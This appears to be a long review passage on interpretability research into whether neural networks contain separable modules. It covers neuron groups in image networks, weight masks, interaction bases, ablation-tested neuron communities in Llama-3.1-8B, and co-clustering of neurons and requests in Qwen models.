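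## Do groups found in small networks and image models do separate jobs?

In image networks, the groups that partitioning finds are often more important than random groups of the same size, but there is much less evidence that each group has its own job. Experiments that start from a task instead of a graph do find separate parts, so a graph of neurons may miss some divisions.

### Comparing groups with random ones

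Hod and colleagues tested six kinds of image network, from small ones that classify handwritten digits to three large ones trained on ImageNet. They used spectral clustering to divide the smaller networks into 16 groups and the ImageNet networks into 32. They used either weights or squared correlations as edges, and clustered either the whole network at once or each layer with its neighbours, which gave four partitions per network.

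If a group does a necessary job that no other group does, removing it should lower the network's accuracy. If it does only that job, its neurons should respond to related things. Hod and colleagues call the first property importance and the second coherence. They measured importance by setting all weights into and out of a group to zero and recording the fall in accuracy on new images.

They measured coherence in three ways. The class range is the difference between the largest and smallest fall in accuracy across the classes, so it is high if, for example, removing a group makes the network worse only at recognizing trucks. For the visualization score, they used gradients to design an image that activates the group's neurons as strongly as possible, then added up the absolute values of those neurons before the ReLU. The third measure, output entropy, is the network's uncertainty about the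 class of that image, which is low if the group is closely tied to one class.

They compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. A group that ranks r-th among the 20 has a percentile p of (r − 0.5) / 20, and they combine the percentiles of n groups into

F = −(1/n) Σ ln p_i

F is 0.98 on average if the groups are no better than random ones, and 3.69 if every group ranks first. A few outstanding groups can produce a high F, because the logarithm gives most weight to the lowest percentiles. For example, F would be 1.86 if half the groups ranked first and half ranked last. Hod and colleagues therefore also report the average of 2x / (x + μ), where x is a group's result and μ is the mean for its random groups. This shows whether the typical group differs from random ones.

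The following table gives the number of partitions, out of four, for which F was significantly above 0.98.

| Network | Importance | Class range | Visualization score | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Small convolutional network, digits | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | not tested | not tested | 4 | 0 |
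| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 4 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

The groups passed the importance test in 19 of 20 cases. The highest F was 2.54, for VGG-16 with weights as edges and the whole network clustered at once. In that case, the drop in accuracy from removing a typical group was roughly 50% larger than from removing a random one. However, the typical group was clearly more important than random ones in only 5 of the 20 cases. With the same kind of partition, the VGGs trained on CIFAR-10 had an F of 1.50, but removing a typical group reduced accuracy only about half as much as removing a random one, because the partition had separated a few vital groups from many dispensable ones.

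The coherence results depended on the measure. The groups passed on the visualization score in 15 of 20 cases but on class range in only 2, and their average class range was narrower than that of random groups in all 20. A single image can often strongly activate a whole group, but removing the group rarely harms one class in particular. A group that detected fur or straight edges would behave this way, because many classes depend on those features.

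The visualization score is a less independent test for groups based on correlations than for groups based on weights. One image can drive all the neurons in a correlation-based group because their activations rise and fall together. This may be why the correlation-based groups in the CIFAR-10 networks scored about twice as high as random ones. The weight-based groups are better evidence, and they passed in 7 of 10 cases.

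The division was clearer in MLPs trained to add two digits shown side by side in an image, a task Filan and colleagues also used. Almost every group in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the image, while random groups were less selective. Hod and colleagues present this as an illustration, separate from their main tests. They note that their measures do not identify what a group does, and recommend using the measures to find groups that deserve closer study.

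### Effects on particular classes

*Inner Information Analysis Algorithm for Deep Neural Network Based on Community* (Lan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports some large effects on single classes. Its method, InnerSightNet, groups neurons that have similar connections to the layers before and after, much as Watanabe and colleagues did. It first uses thresholds to mark each positive or negative connection as present or absent. Convolutional channels have no single weight between them, so the method compares their outputs on the same images.

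InnerSightNet then assumes that each community c has its own probability τ_ic of a connection to each neuron i in the neighbouring layers. With A_ik = 1 if neuron k has that connection and 0 otherwise, the probability that k belongs to c is proportional to

π_c × Π_i τ_ic^(A_ik) × (1 − τ_ic)^(1 − A_ik)

where π_c is the share of neurons in the community. The full formula has such a product for positive and negative connections in each direction. The algorithm alternates between estimating the memberships from the probabilities and the probabilities from the memberships. It tries between 1 and 20 communities and keeps the number with the best score, which combines a variant of modularity with measures of how similarly the neurons in each community respond.

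In a network that reads digits, with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 neurons, this produced 14, 15 and 10 communities. Removing one community from the first layer lowered accuracy on the digit 3 by about 33 percentage points, but on 1 and 2 by only 5 to 6. Lan and colleagues suggest that the community detects curves and angles that these digits share. They proposed this role after seeing the results, and their main results don't compare the communities with random groups of the same size. That comparison matters because random groups in Hod and colleagues' networks usually had a wider class range than the real ones.

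Lan and colleagues also tested a convolutional network that tells cats from dogs with 98.7% accuracy on 1,000 test images. Removing a 47-channel community from the second layer left the accuracy unchanged. Removing a 14-channel community lowered it to 94.2%, and removing a 3-channel community lowered it to 98.1%, but removing both of these lowered it to 69.9%. Each of the two apparently makes up for much of the loss of the other.

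They describe the largest community in each layer as noise, because removing any one of the three hardly affects accuracy. Removing the one in the third layer raised accuracy to 98.8%, a difference of one image. Removing all three at once lowered accuracy to 93.6%, a loss of 51 images, so together they must contribute something. The network still reached that accuracy with only the other 70 of its 224 channels.

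### Similar inputs or similar effects

Two neurons can be similar because they respond to the same things or because they have the same effects. Suppose neurons A and B both respond to a loop at the top of a digit, but A makes the network more likely to answer 9 and B more likely to answer 8. Neuron C responds to a long vertical stroke and also makes 9 more likely. Grouping the neurons by what they respond to puts A with B, while grouping them by their effects puts A with C.

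Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared these two approaches, which they call upstream and downstream. One of their upstream measures is

S_ij = | mean of g_i · g_j |

where g_i lists how much neuron i's activation changes with each input pixel. A downstream measure has the same form, but its lists contain the change in each of the ten outputs when the neuron's activation changes. The other upstream measure is the covariance of the two activations. The other downstream measure is a second derivative of the training loss, which indicates how far one neuron's effect on the loss depends on the other neuron. Each measure also has a normalized version, making eight in total.

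Lange and colleagues trained 270 networks on handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. They then grouped the neurons in each layer by maximizing modularity under each measure. The upstream measures generally produced similar groups, as did the downstream measures, but there was little similarity between the upstream and downstream groups. This difference was already present in 500 untrained networks, and training narrowed it only slightly.

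A community in a correlation graph is therefore a hypothesis about what its neurons respond to, while ablation measures their effects. This may partly explain why Hod and colleagues' groups scored well on visualization but badly on class range. The evidence comes from very small networks and one easy task, although Lange and colleagues expect the disagreement to hold more widely.

Dropout raised modularity more than L1 or L2 regularization did, although Lange and colleagues had expected it to lower modularity. The number of groups hardly changed, but the neurons within each group became near-copies of each other, perhaps so that a copy can take over when dropout switches a neuron off. Lange and colleagues suggest this may explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues' weight graphs easier to divide.

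A group of neurons could also seem important just because they are near-copies of one another, even if the group has no interesting job. Suppose 50 neurons represent ten features, with five copies of each. Removing all five copies of one feature destroys that feature, but removing five random neurons almost always leaves at least one copy of every feature.

Hod and colleagues give two reasons to think that copies do not explain all their results. Groups based on correlations should pick up copies more readily than groups based on weights, but they were not reliably more important or coherent. Hod and colleagues also trained VGGs without dropout or L2 regularization, which should have fewer copies, and report that many groups still passed the tests. The second argument is hard to check because their paper prints the same figures for the ablation and visualization tests of these networks, presumably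 by mistake.

### Finding parts from tasks

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) look for modules that are sets of weights, and they do so without partitioning a graph. They argue that grouping neurons can be misleading because a neuron may only pass signals along, like a wire. Two computations can pass through the same neuron while using different weights.

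They freeze the weights of a trained network and give each weight a probability of being kept, initially 0.9. They then train these probabilities on a single task, with a penalty for keeping weights that the task doesn't need. After this training, they keep the weights whose probability is above 0.5. This selection is called a mask, and the weights it keeps are the module for that task.

In one experiment, neural networks had to calculate a + b and c + d, both modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. A feedforward network received one pair at a time, so it could in principle have used the same weights for both.

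| Weights kept | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Mask for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except the mask for a + b | 20% | 94% |

The network had learned addition twice, in largely separate sets of weights. An LSTM, a type of network that processes its input in steps, showed this even more clearly. When the two tasks were addition and multiplication with the same inputs and outputs, the networks shared more weights in the first and last layers and fewer in between. Sharing therefore depended more on whether the tasks used the same inputs and outputs than on whether they used the same operation. Csordás and colleagues conclude that networks tend to use different weights for different functions but do not reuse weights for the same function.

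If this holds generally, communities may also reflect where information comes from more than what kind of computation is done on it. For example, the groups that responded to the left or right half of an image might do the same job on different digits.

The lack of reuse also appeared in networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Csordás and colleagues trained the networks on all the commands, then trained a mask on a set in which "jump" appeared only by itself. In the LSTM, the mask removed almost half of the output layer's weights for "jump", and the remaining network did poorly on commands that combined "jump" with other words. The LSTM had apparently learned separate patterns for these combinations instead of a single rule for "jump".

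Csordás and colleagues found class-specific weights in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They trained a mask on nine of the ten classes and kept the last layer intact, so the missing class was still connected to its output. Accuracy on the missing class fell sharply, while accuracy on the others changed little. Without the weights for airplanes, the network often mistook airplanes for birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues' groups of neurons seldom had such specific effects. One possible reason is that classes share neurons but not all the weights between those neurons. However, training a mask also selects for weights that the other classes don't need, which makes it more likely to find class-specific ones.

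Choosing which weights to keep is itself a kind of training, so a mask could create a way of doing the task that the full network never used. This is less likely if the network fails at the task when the selected weights are removed, as in the third row of the table. A more basic limitation is that the researcher must already know which task to look for. Community detection is attractive for large models mainly because it does not require this.

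### Directions instead of neurons

No partitioning method can separate two computations that are mixed together in the same nodes. Suppose neurons A and B hold mixtures of two unrelated quantities, with A = x + y and B = x − y, and the next layer calculates C = A + B and D = A − B. C depends only on x and D only on y, so the network performs two separate computations. But A and B both connect to C and D with weights of size 1, so no division of this graph has a modularity above 0, and ablating either A or B damages both results. If the nodes are instead the directions A + B and A − B, each has an edge to only one result, and dividing the graph into those two pairs gives a modularity of 0.5, the maximum for two groups.

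The choice of nodes can matter more than the choice of method. Hod and colleagues used neurons as nodes throughout. Their results for the CIFAR-10 networks were similar with 8, 12 or 16 groups, and across their experiments, neither grouping neurons by weights nor grouping them by correlations was clearly better. But Csordás and colleagues found class-specific parts using individual weights, and Saha and colleagues could separate tasks using directions when neurons did not work.

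Bushnaq and colleagues search for suitable directions with their Local Interaction Basis, working backwards from the last layer. They first use principal component analysis to find the directions in which a layer's activations vary, then rescale the activations to have equal variance along each direction. For every input, they calculate how each feature in the next layer responds to a small change along each direction. A singular value decomposition of these gradients gives a new set of perpendicular directions, ordered by their influence on the next layer.

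The theory behind the method concerns degeneracy, the freedom to change a network's parameters without changing its behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues show that removing some kinds of degeneracy can leave a graph with fewer interactions. They also argue that training should favour modular networks. If the loss is w₁², then w₂ and w₃ can both change without affecting it. If the loss is w₁²w₂², then at w₁ = w₂ = 0 either parameter can change alone, but changing both raises the loss. Free changes in separate modules cannot interfere with each other in this way, so modular networks should have more parameter settings with the same behaviour, which makes training more likely to reach one of them. This argument assumes that other things are equal, and Bushnaq and colleagues note that real networks may have no modular solutions with low loss.

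They tested the method on small transformers that add two numbers modulo 113. This is a useful test because researchers had already worked out how such networks do it. The networks represent numbers as waves and score each possible answer a with a sum of terms like

cos( 2πk (x + y − a) / 113 )

The sum is highest for the right answer, where every cosine is 1. A network uses several frequencies k. These should interact little, so each frequency should form its own module.

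Bushnaq and colleagues trained five networks and ran the Leiden algorithm on their interaction graphs. In the network they selected as the simplest, the modules mostly separated the three main frequencies, 49, 38 and 36. To get this result, they lowered the resolution parameter from 1 to 0.5. The modules in the other networks were less clear, and the researchers conclude that the search works "sometimes but not reliably". A researcher who didn't know a network's algorithm could not choose the resolution by checking the modules against the right answer.

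The new basis was better at finding a single function in MLPs trained on CIFAR-10. In each layer, one direction was almost entirely responsible for telling animals from vehicles, whereas principal component analysis alone spread this distinction over several directions. The animal or vehicle label explained only 54% of the variation along this direction, so the rest could have been noise or a second function. To find out, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced each image's value with the average for its true category, animal or vehicle. Accuracy across the ten classes rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some improvement is unsurprising because the replacement gave the network information about the right answer, but the increase shows that later layers use this direction to separate animals from vehicles.

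The results on language models were weak. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions mostly tracked a word's position in the text, but a random selection of other directions was hard to interpret. The interactions were slightly sparser than with principal component analysis in some layers, but still dense, and Bushnaq and colleagues found no evidence of modularity in the graphs. They suspect their choice of basis was at fault. The method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, but a language model may represent many more features as overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can contain many more features than the layer has dimensions.

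## Which small groups of neurons in a language model cause its predictions?

Bushnaq and colleagues found no modules among the directions they tried in a language model, but researchers have had more success with individual neurons. Arora and colleagues looked in Llama-3.1-8B for circuits, which are small sets of parts that account for one behaviour. Their main test was subject-verb agreement. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". They kept the neurons with the highest attribution, replaced the activations of all the others with averages, and calculated

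faithfulness = [ m(C) − m(∅) ] / [ m(M) − m(∅) ]

where m is the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong verb. They measured this gap with only the circuit working (C), with none of the neurons working (∅) and with the whole model working (M). A circuit of about 200 neurons had a faithfulness close to 1, and removing those neurons destroyed nearly all of the preference for the right verb. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons, which used the coordinates of each layer's output, where the neurons are already mixed together. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

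Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high attribution, selected 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Altering the activity of five of the groups changed the model's top prediction, but altering the "state" group did not. The groups matched categories from earlier research on another model, but the researchers knew those categories when they sorted the neurons. They say that circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and call for principled ways to cluster them.

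Community detection can find these groups without anyone choosing them or the behaviours in advance. Shilov and colleagues, most of whom work at the interpretability company Goodfire, applied it to millions of ordinary texts and then tested the resulting groups by ablation.

### From prompts to candidate groups

The study used 10 million prompts, each a piece of text that stops where the model has to predict the next token. Half came from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical web pages. Shilov and colleagues added nearly half a million prompts of material such as computer code and quiz questions.

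The co-occurrence graph uses the five neurons per layer with the highest attribution (activation times gradient) at the last token of each prompt, excluding the last two layers.

They checked the attribution score against 28 neurons in layer 18 that Feucht and colleagues had linked to addition. On plain additions, the 40 highest-scoring of the layer's 14,336 neurons included 17 of these 28. On questions about weekdays, the top 40 included 14 of the 15 neurons known to take part. The score therefore finds many of the right neurons, but not all.

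Shilov and colleagues then ran the Leiden algorithm with the Constant Potts Model at six resolutions, γ = 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. Since the edge weights are z-scores, γ is roughly the lowest average z-score per pair that a community can have, and these values are high. For example, two neurons that each appear for 10,000 of the 10 million prompts would appear together 10 times by chance, but they would need to appear together about 820 times to reach a z-score of 256.

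They removed the 17 "always on" neurons from the results, kept communities with up to 128 neurons, and pooled the communities from all six resolutions.

### Three tests by ablation

The tests compare the model's predictions before and after ablation, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p, q) = Σ p(t) × ln[ p(t) / q(t) ], summed over all possible next tokens t

Here p is the original probability of each token and q is its probability after ablation. The divergence is 0 if nothing changes. If the model was originally certain of one token, a divergence of 0.2 means that the token's probability has fallen to 0.82, and a divergence of 0.7 means that it has fallen to 0.50. (This assumes natural logarithms, the usual choice.)

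| Test | Neurons set to zero in the tested layers | Divergence needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

If the model can do without a layer, any group in that layer will seem sufficient, because removing the other neurons does no harm. Testing for layer necessity excludes these cases. In the study, a community explains a prompt if it passes all three tests in the same layers.

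Those layers may be only some of the layers the community occupies. Shilov and colleagues also tested shorter stretches of the community's list of layers, so a community in six layers had 21 chances to pass on each prompt. With thousands of communities and this many chances, some groups will pass by luck, so the results need to be compared with those for groups that have the wrong members.

### Six neurons after "an"

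The community that promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an" passed the tests on 20,339 new prompts, 99.7% of which ended in the article "an". To find out how often the community matters after "an", Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 prompts ending in the article, whether or not the community had passed the tests on them. They tested six of the community's neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14.

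Removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. The probability of the model's original first choice, which averaged 0.57, changed by 0.42 on average. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts. When the researchers kept only the six neurons and four always-on ones, removing the other 86,006 in these layers, the median divergence was only 0.053.

Removing every neuron in the six layers except the four always-on ones gave a median of 3.15, less than removing only the six neurons. Some of the other neurons may favour words that don't fit after "an", and so harm the prediction more when the six neurons are missing. The six neurons hardly mattered in common expressions such as "to give you an example", where the earlier words are probably enough to predict the next one.

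The six neurons are largely interchangeable. Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 combinations of keeping and removing them on 100 prompts where the community passed. They switched off the rest of the six layers, except for the always-on neurons.

| Members kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
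| Layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. The neuron in layer 14 contributes most to the prediction, but the others can sustain the prediction without it. Someone who removed only one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that none of the six mattered.

Other communities are much more fragile. One group of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 helps the model repeat a name from earlier in the text. Removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A community can consist of neurons that nearly substitute for one another, or it can depend on one member. The three tests don't distinguish these cases, and they don't penalize a community for including neurons that contribute nothing.

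### How many predictions the groups explain

At least one community passed all three tests on 10.3% of the new prompts. A single community passed in at least four layers at once on 8.7% of prompts, and in at least twelve on 3.3%. Communities of 16 neurons or fewer were enough for 6.7% of prompts.

"Explained" here refers only to the layers where a community passes, and only to the last token of the prompt. If an addition community passes in layers 18 and 19, its members can stand in for nearly all the other neurons in those two layers at that token. The other 30 layers, the attention components and all the processing of earlier tokens still work normally. Even a community that passes in twelve layers leaves the neurons of the other 20 untouched. The result therefore does not mean that small groups produce a tenth of the model's predictions by themselves.

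The best single resolution, γ = 256, explained 5.7% of prompts, and the best pair, 128 and 512, explained 8.1%. Six resolutions together explained 10.3%, and using 14 raised this only to 10.4%. The model evidently has groups of very different tightness, as expected if small mechanisms exist alongside looser ones. Coverage was almost the same (10.2%) on the prompts used to build the communities, which is good evidence that the groups are not accidents of one sample.

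The comparison with wrong groups comes from a smaller experiment with one million prompts. Shilov and colleagues took the communities that had explained at least one prompt and randomly swapped neurons between them within each layer. The swaps preserved each community's size and layers, as well as the number of communities each neuron belonged to. They also built new communities using different scores to choose the five neurons per layer.

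| Communities based on | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient, as in the main study | 9.94% |
| Gradient only | 6.31% |
| Activation only, three versions | 2.53% to 2.74% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |

The right grouping has more than three times the coverage of the shuffled groups, but the shuffled groups' 2.91% is not negligible. One likely reason is that a few neurons have strong effects whichever neurons they are grouped with. For example, a shuffled group containing the critical copying neuron might still pass the test on some prompts.

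Groups based only on activation did no better than the shuffled ones. They may still be better than random neurons, because every neuron in the shuffled groups came from a community that had already worked. Still, the result suggests that neurons that activate strongly at the same time often have little joint effect on the prediction. Using gradients to build the graph is probably a better way to find groups with causal effects.

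### What the groups do

The following examples show the model's first choice before and after Shilov and colleagues removed a community, with its probability.

| Apparent job | Neurons | End of the prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | "into five envelopes so that there" | are (1.00) | is (0.65) |
| Detect a plural -s | 9 | "Finally, some NGOs" | are (0.13) | leaders (0.53) |
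| Copy a name from the text | 7 | "camouflages as Delta.exe should check the" | Delta (1.00) | location (0.85) |
| Add and subtract | 8 | "43 active cases (40 at the border and" | three (0.88) | four (0.65) |
| Multiply and divide | 42 | "799 = 17 x" | 47 (1.00) | 43 (0.51) |
| Promote "each other" | 6 | "often come together to help" | each (0.81) | their (0.67) |

In both arithmetic examples, the new answer is wrong but close. Other parts of the model may produce a rough estimate that the community makes exact, but two examples aren't enough to establish this.

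Some communities lower the probability of a word. Removing one such community, two neurons in layer 29, raised the probability of "fractions" from 0.21 to 0.74 in a sentence where it was already the model's top prediction.

Shilov and colleagues asked a language model to classify the 5,281 communities at γ = 256 that explained at least ten prompts. They gave it up to 100 prompts for each community, along with the predictions before and after ablation.

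| Class | Share of explained prompts | Share of communities |
|---|---|---|
| Completing common phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Token suppression | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Completing parts of words | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Vocabulary of a topic | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Other | 2.5% | 5.3% |

Most of these jobs are basic. Few communities handle grammar, but each applies to many prompts because articles and verbs are so common. Retrieval and computation, which include copying, arithmetic and factual recall, make up 2.9% of the explained prompts. This resolution explains 5.7% of all prompts, so that is only about one prompt in 600. A safety researcher studying how a model plans or deceives will find little here that is directly relevant.

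Neurons that suppress tokens are concentrated in the last layers, and those for retrieval and computation around layers 17 to 22.

The labels are less certain than the ablation results. Shilov and colleagues warn that some may be wrong or too broad. They also told the classifier how rare two of the 23 detailed labels should be, based on a manual review of 1,378 communities, so its percentages are not wholly independent of that review.

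### What the search can miss

Even when no community explains a prompt, the model's prediction may still depend on a small group of neurons. One reason the method can miss such a group is that its graph covers only the last token. In "2+5=", some neurons may process the 2 and the 5 where they occur, and others may combine them at the equals sign. The graph can include only the neurons at the equals sign.

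Each run of Leiden also puts every neuron in exactly one community. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of the chat version of the same model that promotes "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. If there were one community for computer security and another for the Bible, a single run could put this neuron in only one of them. Pooling six resolutions allows some overlap, but only between communities from different runs.

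Shilov and colleagues found that their results were sensitive to the data used to build the graph. Behaviours that are rare in the prompts are harder to discover because they produce few co-occurrences to count. They speculate that models reserve small groups of neurons for frequent tasks with precise answers, such as closing a parenthesis, but the search could also have missed small groups for rare tasks, which would produce the same pattern.

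The ablations set activations to zero, which may have caused some of the damage in the necessity tests by putting later layers into abnormal states. This objection is weaker for the sufficiency results, because the model kept its prediction after "an" even with almost every neuron in six layers set to zero.

### Are neurons the right units?

Published debate so far has focused more on the broader claim that single neurons are meaningful units than on this particular study. That claim matters for any graph of neurons because a partition assigns each neuron to a single group, even if the neuron has two unrelated functions.

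In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that most neurons only appear to mix unrelated things. His best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He reinterprets it as a detector of V shapes. He also examined the two poles of neurons (their positive and negative activations) in the language model Qwen3-32B. He tentatively estimates that nearly 90% of poles have one main job, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

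Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks this definition of a single job is too loose and still sees unrelated meanings in several of the examples. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does. This objection applies to communities too, because a community that passes a test on thousands of prompts about "an" could still have a second job on prompts that nobody tried.

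A neuron's two poles may have different functions, even if each pole has only one. Shilov and colleagues' graph would merge them, because it has one node per neuron, whatever the sign of its activation. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) treat the poles as separate units and compare them with the features of 13 transcoders, networks trained to imitate a layer's neurons using a few features at a time. In the late layers of most of the models, features that closely matched a single neuron accounted for about half of all feature activity or more. These features were also the ones that tended to reappear when training started from different random values, which makes them less likely to be products of the transcoder.

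Neurons did worse than features in other respects. In early layers of a small Gemma model, almost no feature activity came from features that matched a neuron. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for 1,500 two-word phrases, the best feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as features at their strongest activations, but harder over their whole range. Shilov and colleagues' score favours strong activations, so their graph probably records neurons mostly at the activations that are easiest to interpret.

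Shone and Dunlap also give some support for analyzing models by neuron. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. A person could still make sense of these neurons because they generally represented related concepts, but a search for small groups could easily miss recall that depends on so many neurons.

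The number of neurons involved may also grow with the size of the model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe neurons as sparse, meaning that a few account for most of the computation at any moment. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) objects that their sparsity figures come from one model, and measures 23 models to find how many of the most active neurons each must keep on each token to limit the rise in its loss, a measure of prediction error, to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons.

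By contrast, Shilov and colleagues' graph records five neurons per layer, or 0.03% of the layer's neurons. The graph can show a small group with a strong effect, such as the one for "an", but it omits most of the neurons that seem necessary for accurate predictions in general.

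## What larger modules have been reported in language models?

The neuron communities in Llama-3.1-8B have at most 128 neurons and mostly do small jobs, such as completing common phrases. Other researchers have looked for much larger modules, such as a region for programming or a set of weights for memory. Their studies differ in what they group and in whether they check that changing a group changes the model's output.

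### Features that appear in the same texts

Li and colleagues used spectral clustering to divide their graph of about 16,000 features from Gemma-2-2b, with phi coefficients as edge weights. They call the resulting groups lobes, after the lobes of the brain. With two lobes, one contained features for code and mathematics and the other contained features for ordinary English. With three, the English lobe mainly split into one for short messages and dialogue, such as chat logs and parliamentary proceedings, and one for long scientific papers.

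To find out what each lobe specializes in, Li and colleagues ran 10,000 documents through the model and recorded which lobe had the largest share of its features active in each block of 256 tokens. One lobe stood out in documents with code or mathematics. This is unsurprising, because they had built the lobes from features that appear together in documents from the same collection. The labels therefore describe kinds of text rather than the computations the lobes perform.

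Li and colleagues also tested whether features in the same lobe have similar directions. In one test, they clustered the features again using only the cosine similarities of their directions. The AMI between the new groups and the lobes was 954 standard deviations above its average for shuffled groups. In another, they trained a simple classifier on 80% of the features to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, and tested it on the other 20%. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above its average for random directions.

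These numbers establish that lobes and directions are related, but they don't measure how closely. Suppose both partitions consist of two equal groups. With 16,000 features, shuffling the groups gives AMIs with a standard deviation of about 0.00006, so an AMI of 0.06 would be more than 900 standard deviations above chance. Yet the partitions would agree on only about 64% of the features, compared with 50% by chance. The match Li and colleagues found may be much closer than this.

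Some relation between lobes and directions is also to be expected. A sparse autoencoder tends to activate a feature when the layer's activations point along that feature's direction, so features with similar directions should often be active together. Random directions break this link, so the classifier test would count the link as evidence of lobes. Li and colleagues note that they have not explained why the structure forms, and they did not ablate a lobe to see what the model would lose.

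### Neurons and topics together

*Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched all layers at once for modules in three Qwen2.5 chat models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. It used 8,400 requests in seven categories: coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. It set aside 1,400 requests for testing and used the rest to find modules.

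They start with a table that has a row for each neuron and a column for each request. The entry A_ij is neuron i's average absolute activation on request j, measured in standard deviations from that neuron's own average. They then divide the neurons and the requests together into K modules. Module k has a set of neurons U_k and a set of requests S_k, and every neuron and request belongs to exactly one module. The seven categories play no part in this step. The best division is the one with the highest value of

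score = ξ × B

ξ = ( sum of A_ij over all i and j in the same module ) / Σ_k |U_k| |S_k|

B = K / Σ_k [ 1 / ( |U_k| |S_k| ) ]

The first factor, ξ, is the average activation of neurons on requests in their own module. The second factor, B, is high when the modules are similar in size. Without B, the search tends to return one huge module and many tiny ones.

The balance factor, B, strongly affects the score. Suppose there are 100 neurons, 100 requests and two modules. An even split puts 50 neurons and 50 requests in each module, so B is 2,500. If one module has 90 of each and the other has 10 of each, B is only 198. The uneven split would need an average activation almost 13 times as high to get the same score. If a model had one large general module and a few small specialized ones, breaking up the large one would usually raise the score.

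The algorithm, IterD, begins with a rough division from a standard method such as k-means. It holds the requests fixed and moves each neuron in turn to whichever module gives the highest score. Then it holds the neurons fixed and does the same for the requests, and it repeats both steps until nothing moves. Like Louvain, it makes the best single move available each time, so the result may depend on the starting division and the order of the moves.

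This method clusters without building a graph of ties between neurons, so it is not community detection in the usual sense. Spectral co-clustering, one of the methods Yu and colleagues used for comparison, treats the table as a two-sided graph, with neurons on one side and requests on the other.

The following table gives the results for the largest model with ten modules. The balance and score are in millions. The last column is the accuracy of a simple classifier that predicts each test request's category using only the average activation of each of the ten modules. Guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

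| Method | Average activation (ξ) | Balance (B) | Score | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IterD | 0.702 | 35.9 | 25.2 | 75.4% |
| Spectral co-clustering | 0.522 | 32.3 | 16.9 | 64.9% |
| K-means | 0.639 | 20.6 | 13.1 | 70.7% |
| Mini-batch k-means | 0.624 | 20.1 | 12.5 | 73.4% |
| Agglomerative clustering | 0.518 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 73.0% |
| Spectral clustering | 0.384 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 61.4% |

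IterD's lead in the score is weak evidence that its modules are better, because it is the only method in the table that tries to maximize this score. The classifier's accuracy is a more independent measure. IterD had the highest accuracy in all 24 comparisons across models, numbers of modules and two types of classifier, but its lead was sometimes tiny, at about three of the 1,400 test requests with five modules in the smallest model. The score is also a poor guide to accuracy, since spectral co-clustering has the second-highest score in the table but the second-lowest accuracy.

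Yu and colleagues named each module by showing another language model the requests that activated it most strongly. With ten modules, one was named "Algorithmic Programming". With twenty, it split into narrower modules such as "Code Analysis & Debugging" and "Software & System Programming". Yu and colleagues interpret this split as evidence of a hierarchy of functions in the model, but a method that has to return more groups must split some of them, and sorting the requests by topic, without using any data about neurons, could produce the same hierarchy. Some of the names, such as "Short, Direct Queries" and "Non-English Language Content", describe the form of the request rather than an operation.

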